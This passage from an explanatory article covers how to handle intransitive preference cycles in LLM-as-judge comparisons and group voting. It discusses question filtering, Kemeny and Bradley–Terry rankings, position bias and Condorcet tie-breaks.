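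Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, filtered questions instead of single judgments. GPT-5 and a smaller judge compared 20 chatbots on 80 questions, each in its original wording and four paraphrases. In each subject category, they kept the 25 of 50 question versions with the fewest short cycles and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to rank the chatbots. They then measured how far this ranking was from one based on people's votes, where 0 means identical and 1 means reversed. Filtering reduced the distance from 0.068 to 0.056 for GPT-5 and from 0.083 to 0.070 for the smaller judge, though it helped in only five of the eight categories for each.

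They also checked how well the Bradley–Terry scores described the judgments. GPT-5's judgments raised at least two warnings of a poor fit in two of the eight categories without filtering, and in none with filtering. But even the unfiltered scores predicted new comparisons about as well as the raw win rates. So a single score per chatbot may be a reasonable summary of judgments averaged over many questions, even if some individual questions produce cycles.

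*Close and Sort* keeps all the judgments and looks for a better ranking of the options. It approximates a judge's preferences with two numbers per option, using the same formula as the general preference model described earlier. When preferences fit this formula exactly, it finds the best weighted Kemeny ranking quickly, even if they contain cycles. On sets of seven chatbots where the judge's majority answers formed a cycle, the gap between the ranking's score and the best possible score was 44% smaller than with Borda rankings. The score measures agreement with the judge's own answers, so the method summarizes those answers more faithfully but doesn't make them more accurate.

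Filters are risky for ballots because they treat a cycle as a sign of error. Suppose a model reads Condorcet's three ballots and gets each pair right 90% of the time. In 73% of rounds, it gets all three pairs right and so reports a cycle. A filter that removes cycles would discard all these rounds and keep only rounds that contain a mistake. Huang and colleagues show that taking the majority answer on each pair over enough repeats can recover a true cycle, whereas filtering out every cycle can produce only a ranking. *Voting with the Graph* also acknowledges that its method may remove valid preferences that are intransitive.

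### Errors that leave no cycle

None of these methods can correct an error that leaves the judgments consistent with a ranking. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, E. If the model's only error is to choose E over A, the Kemeny method restores the true order. If its only error is to choose B over A, there is no cycle, and every procedure in the table puts B first. The most likely errors are those on close pairs, and these are therefore often the least likely to create a cycle.

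Repeating the questions also doesn't correct a consistent error about ballots. In the venue example, a model that follows Borda points consistently chooses B over A, and both over C. Copeland, Kemeny, Bradley–Terry, the top cycle and the maximal lottery then all select B, although voters prefer A to B by 3 to 2. Their agreement is not independent evidence for B, because they all use the same wrong answer about A and B. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their consistency measures cannot detect a judge with a perfectly consistent bias, and Huang and colleagues say the same of their checks.

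A cycle doesn't help a procedure find the right option either. On the ten ballots described earlier, X is the Condorcet winner, but the threshold rule chooses Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. If the model gives these answers every time, the Copeland method ties all three options and a maximal lottery gives each a probability of one third, because nothing in the answers distinguishes X from the other two.

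The ballots contain the missing information. If the group wants majority rule and its members have submitted rankings, an ordinary program can count them without asking the model to judge any pair. If the members have written messages instead, the model can turn each message into a ranking for the program to count. The model may still misread a message, but each person can check their own ranking, which is much easier than checking a verdict about the whole group.

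### Matching the remedy to the cause

If a cycle comes from sampling noise, the remedy is to collect more answers. A ranking method applied to one answer per pair can remove the cycle without correcting the mistake that caused it. For example, suppose the true order is A > B > C and the model's only mistake is choosing C over A. The rankings A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B each contradict one judgment, so they tie under the Kemeny method, which gives no basis for choosing the correct one.

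Because of position bias, the evaluator should present each pair in both orders. With answers in only one order, a Bradley–Terry fit would treat the bias as a preference. The evaluator should average the results from the two orders before applying any procedure, because recording a tie whenever the answer changes with the order can block a sorting algorithm, as it probably did in *LLM-RankFusion*.

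If a cycle persists after the group repeats the comparisons and changes how they are presented, the group should question the rule behind it. In the ten-person example, the rule switches between the average rating and the lowest one. The group should choose the standard itself, whether one of these or majority rule, and name it in the prompt. Du's models applied a named rule without error, at least when only two people had rated the options.

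A mixture of rankings needs a similar decision. Chawla and colleagues point out that an aggregate ranking does not match how people experience a model. Someone who asks once gets an answer based on whichever ranking the model uses that time. If the model sometimes compares venues by price and sometimes by distance, the prompt should specify which matters more.

If the ballots themselves have no Condorcet winner, the assistant should report this and name the members of the top cycle, so that the group can rule out the other options. The group can then use a tie-break that it agreed on before seeing the result, such as the Borda count, another vote or a maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* recommends the lottery for training language models because a maximal lottery always selects a Condorcet winner if one exists and otherwise spreads the probability over several options.

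*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with at least three voters and random rankings, the probability that the majority relation contains a cycle approaches 1 as the number of options grows. Real groups usually agree more than random voters do, and a cycle may involve only losing options. The assistant should therefore check for a Condorcet winner before it reports a deadlock.
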